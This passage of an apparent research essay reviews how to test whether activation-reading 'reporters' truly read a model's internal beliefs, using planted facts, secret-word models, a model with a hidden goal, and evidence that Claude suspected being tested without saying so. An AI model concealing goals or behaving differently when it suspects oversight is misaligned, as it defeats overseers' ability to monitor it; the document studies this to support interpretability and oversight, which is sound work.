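Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training questions instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the predictor's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the predictor's activations on that text. Replacing LatentQA's questions with these raised the score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. However, the correct answers come from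 what the predictor goes on to write, so training rewards forecasting its output, which may differ from its beliefs.

A human simulator that uses only the recovered text does no better than an equally capable text-only model. The check can therefore expose the simulator on questions that the text-only model gets wrong and the experimenter can answer. But the direct translator may also do no better than the text-only model on ordinary checkable questions, and a simulator that uses the predictor's inferences about people could pass the check by beating a weaker text-only model.

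### Changing the activations

Another check keeps the question the same but inserts activations from a different input. If the answer doesn't change when it should, it came from the question or from the reporter's general knowledge. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps activations in this way while keeping a fixed list of candidate phrases, to test whether the ranking of the phrases follows the activations. The human simulator passes this check, because a viewer shown different footage would believe different things.

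A more informative test keeps the text fixed and changes the predictor. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which three fine-tuned copies of one model, each hiding a different secret word, read the same text. When reading one copy's activations, the reporter, which was trained only on the original model, named another copy's word at no more than 2.8% of positions. A reporter that only recovered the text could not have told the three copies apart, so it couldn't have named the right word for each.

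Experimenters can also alter the activations directly. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the message "Hi." and added a direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to its activations. Their reporter named a relevant concept much more often than either a LatentQA reporter or Llama itself. Since "Hi." contains no clue to the concept, a reporter that simulated someone who had read only the message would fail. This shows only that the reporter can detect an inserted concept, which need not reflect anything the predictor believes.

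### A predictor that doesn't know the answer

Comparing a reporter's accuracy on trained and untrained predictors measures what the predictor's training contributes, as random-encoder baselines do for probes. A less drastic comparison replaces the untrained predictor with a trained one that has not learned the facts in question.

Li and colleagues trained a reporter on facts about invented people, then applied it to an ordinary Llama 3 predictor that had not been trained on those facts. The reporter averaged 27% accuracy on questions about the people's country, favourite food and four other attributes. A similarly trained reporter averaged 24% when the predictor had also learned the facts. Some correct answers were probably guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But accuracy was no higher when the predictor had learned the facts, which suggests that the answers came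 mainly from the reporter.

If accuracy does fall on an untrained predictor, the reporter may be unable to read the predictor's activations. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral reporter on Llama 3's activations, and it averaged 8% on the factual questions where Llama's own reporter got 64%. The activations contained the information, but the Ministral reporter hadn't learned to use it.

A human simulator that does all its own reasoning could score equally well with an untrained predictor, once a developer had retrained the simulator to recover the input, so the check would expose it. A simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people would pass, because it would lose accuracy with an untrained predictor, just as the direct translator would.

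### Facts that only the predictor knows

An experimenter can rule out both the text and the reporter's own knowledge as sources of an answer by fine-tuning the predictor, but not the reporter, on new facts. Li and colleagues did this with three sets of invented biographies. In the first, attributes fitted common associations with each person's name. The second shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used made-up names and attributes. The table averages their results for Llama 3 over six attributes.

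| Facts planted in the predictor | Text-only model (%) | Trained reporter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit associations with the name | 15 | 33 |
| Shuffled among people | 1 | 4 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0 | 0 |

With the shuffled facts, the reporter gave the original answers more often than the correct ones, so it seems to have guessed from the names. The last row is a very demanding test, because the reporter would have to produce an invented word it had never seen.

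Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. They showed the predictor only "My name is" and a name, then asked the reporter for facts such as the person's favourite food. Reporters with the full training set averaged about 14% on the open models, compared with 5% for untrained ones, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They argue that the highest achievable score may be low, because the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions. The results suggest that broad training lets a reporter read some planted facts, though training might also make it better at guessing. Running the same reporters with another person's activations would help distinguish reading from guessing.

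Stronger evidence comes from 20 models built by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), each of which gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' reporter had never been trained on a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the predictor followed a secret instruction written in its prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The reporter scored 59% against 52%, but a text-only model that could decode base64 might also find the instruction.

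Planted facts can be unusually easy to read from activations if fine-tuning makes a model represent little else. Cywiński and colleagues reduced this risk for the secret-word models by making ordinary conversation 90% of the training data. The reporter must also lack the planted facts itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let AI agents investigate a model with a hidden goal, and agents given activation descriptions sometimes succeeded even without access to the model's training data. But the describing model started as a copy of the investigated model, so its weights already contained implicit knowledge of the planted documents. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describers trained on an original model work almost as well on lightly fine-tuned copies, which makes it practical to use a describer that was never trained on the planted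 facts.

A reporter that simulated an uninformed person would fail a clean planted-fact test. But passing the test doesn't show how a reporter would answer questions on which people hold mistaken beliefs, because people have no beliefs about a secret word they haven't seen. In the vault example, a developer could run a much closer test by teaching only the predictor that a certain pattern of memory accesses means a faked picture, then showing it an episode with that pattern. The direct translator would report the fake, while a simulator of an ordinary viewer would say the diamond was safe. This test would still concern a trick that the developer understands.

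### When nobody can observe the belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used descriptions to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They couldn't observe what it believed, so they changed its circumstances and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned suspicion more often in tests than in most real use, and tended to mention it less often when the tests were made more realistic. Suspicion appeared in over 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced it.

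These two comparisons don't exclude a human simulator, because a person who read the transcripts would also find realistic ones less suspicious. A third comparison changed the activations directly, by adding or subtracting a direction associated with being told about a test. Adding it increased mentions of suspicion and subtracting it reduced them, including on tests where Claude said nothing about being suspicious. This is better evidence that the descriptions follow the model's internal state, though changing the activations can also change the text the model writes.

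Researchers can also edit a description to change a model's behavior. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a change in a random direction, so the description had identified something that influenced the answer. However, a viewer who read the prompt would have described the reward in the same way. The experiment therefore tests whether the model uses the information in the description, but it can't distinguish a translator from a simulator.

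### What the extra capacity buys

The best argument for a large reporter is that developers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Training a linear probe to detect scientists requires a list of scientists and labelled examples, whereas a language model's description of activations can raise a possibility the developer hadn't considered. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, descriptions of its activations showed that it had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think unprompted descriptions are better evidence than answers to leading questions, because a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer.

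Large reporters may also read non-linear features that linear probes miss. Pan and colleagues suspect that this is why their reporter was better than a linear method at steering a model away from stereotypes. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the two methods also differed in their training. In identifying scientists, accuracy rose from 12% with a one-billion-parameter predictor and reporter to 92% with eight billion. The larger size may have helped the reporter infer answers as well as read them from the activations.

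On narrow questions, the extra capacity has often helped little. Bauer and colleagues trained reporters on specific tasks about written reasoning, but the reporters consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Li and colleagues' reporter scored 24% on the invented people after learning about them, while a linear probe scored 25%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their question-answering reporters' scores by 10 percentage points. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes reporters that gave answers too vague to be proved wrong and confidently made things up when the experimenters pressed for detail.

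A large reporter can also fail to report information it has received. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes reporters that could no longer name a secret word after being fine-tuned on it. An ordinary reporter could still recover the word, and a linear probe could still find it inside the failing reporter. A developer who concluded from the reporter's failure that the predictor had no secret would therefore be wrong.

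Repeated sampling catches some invented answers. On the secret-word task, the unfiltered answers in Bauer and colleagues' study were 46.6% accurate. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement among twenty samples was informative, while asking a reporter to state its confidence as a number was useless. Agreement helps against random guesses because different samples tend to invent different words. But a human simulator's errors are systematic, so all twenty samples could wrongly agree that the diamond is safe.
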